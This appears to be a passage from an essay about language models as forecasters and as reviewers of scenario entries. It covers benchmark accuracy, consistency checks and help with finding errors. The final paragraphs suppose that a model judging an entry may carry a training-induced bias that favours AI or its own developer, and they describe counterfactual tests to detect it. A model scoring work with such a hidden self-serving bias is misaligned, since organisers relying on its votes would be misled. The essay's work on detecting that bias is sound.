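Language models have a more encouraging record in forecasting. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, say that many early claims of near-superforecaster accuracy came from flawed studies, some of which tested models on events they had already read about. They put more trust in a benchmark of questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are made. In the summer of 2024, one of the best models had a Brier score of 0.122 on it, about the same as the public's median forecast (0.121) and worse than the superforecasters' (0.096). Those models are now two years old, and Lee and colleagues report that later ones did significantly better in a separate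 competition.

Models also sometimes give inconsistent probabilities. For example, the chances they give that a candidate will lose by April and that the candidate will lose later may not add up as they should. An organiser can easily test for this by asking a model how likely GDP is to rise by at least 25% in 2041, asking in a separate conversation how likely it is not to, and checking that the two answers add up to 100%.

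These systems may be more useful as assistants. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites research in which forecasters became 23% more accurate with a language model's help, without their forecasts becoming more alike. In scenario review, a model could search each entry for contradictions and arithmetic errors. A person can check any mistake it reports, so its opinion of the entry wouldn't matter. A model might well have caught the error in the WIPP report's borehole figures.

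A model that votes on the entry has a conflict of interest, since the entry describes a world in which AI systems do most of the work and their makers are rich enough to pay for everyone's dividend. An AI company decides how to train the model, and that training may affect how it answers questions about whether AI is safe, useful or fit to govern. Human reviewers who work for AI companies have a similar conflict, but a panel can limit their number. If every model comes from a company that sells AI, the models may all share a bias that comparing their votes wouldn't reveal.

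An organiser can at least look for such a bias. She could give a model two versions of the entry that differ only in whether AI systems or unusually capable civil servants run the tax office, and compare the scores. She could also change which company built the AI systems, to see whether the model favours its own developer. A difference in the first test might be justified, since AI systems and civil servants would run a tax office differently. A higher plausibility score would be harder to justify if only the company's name had changed.
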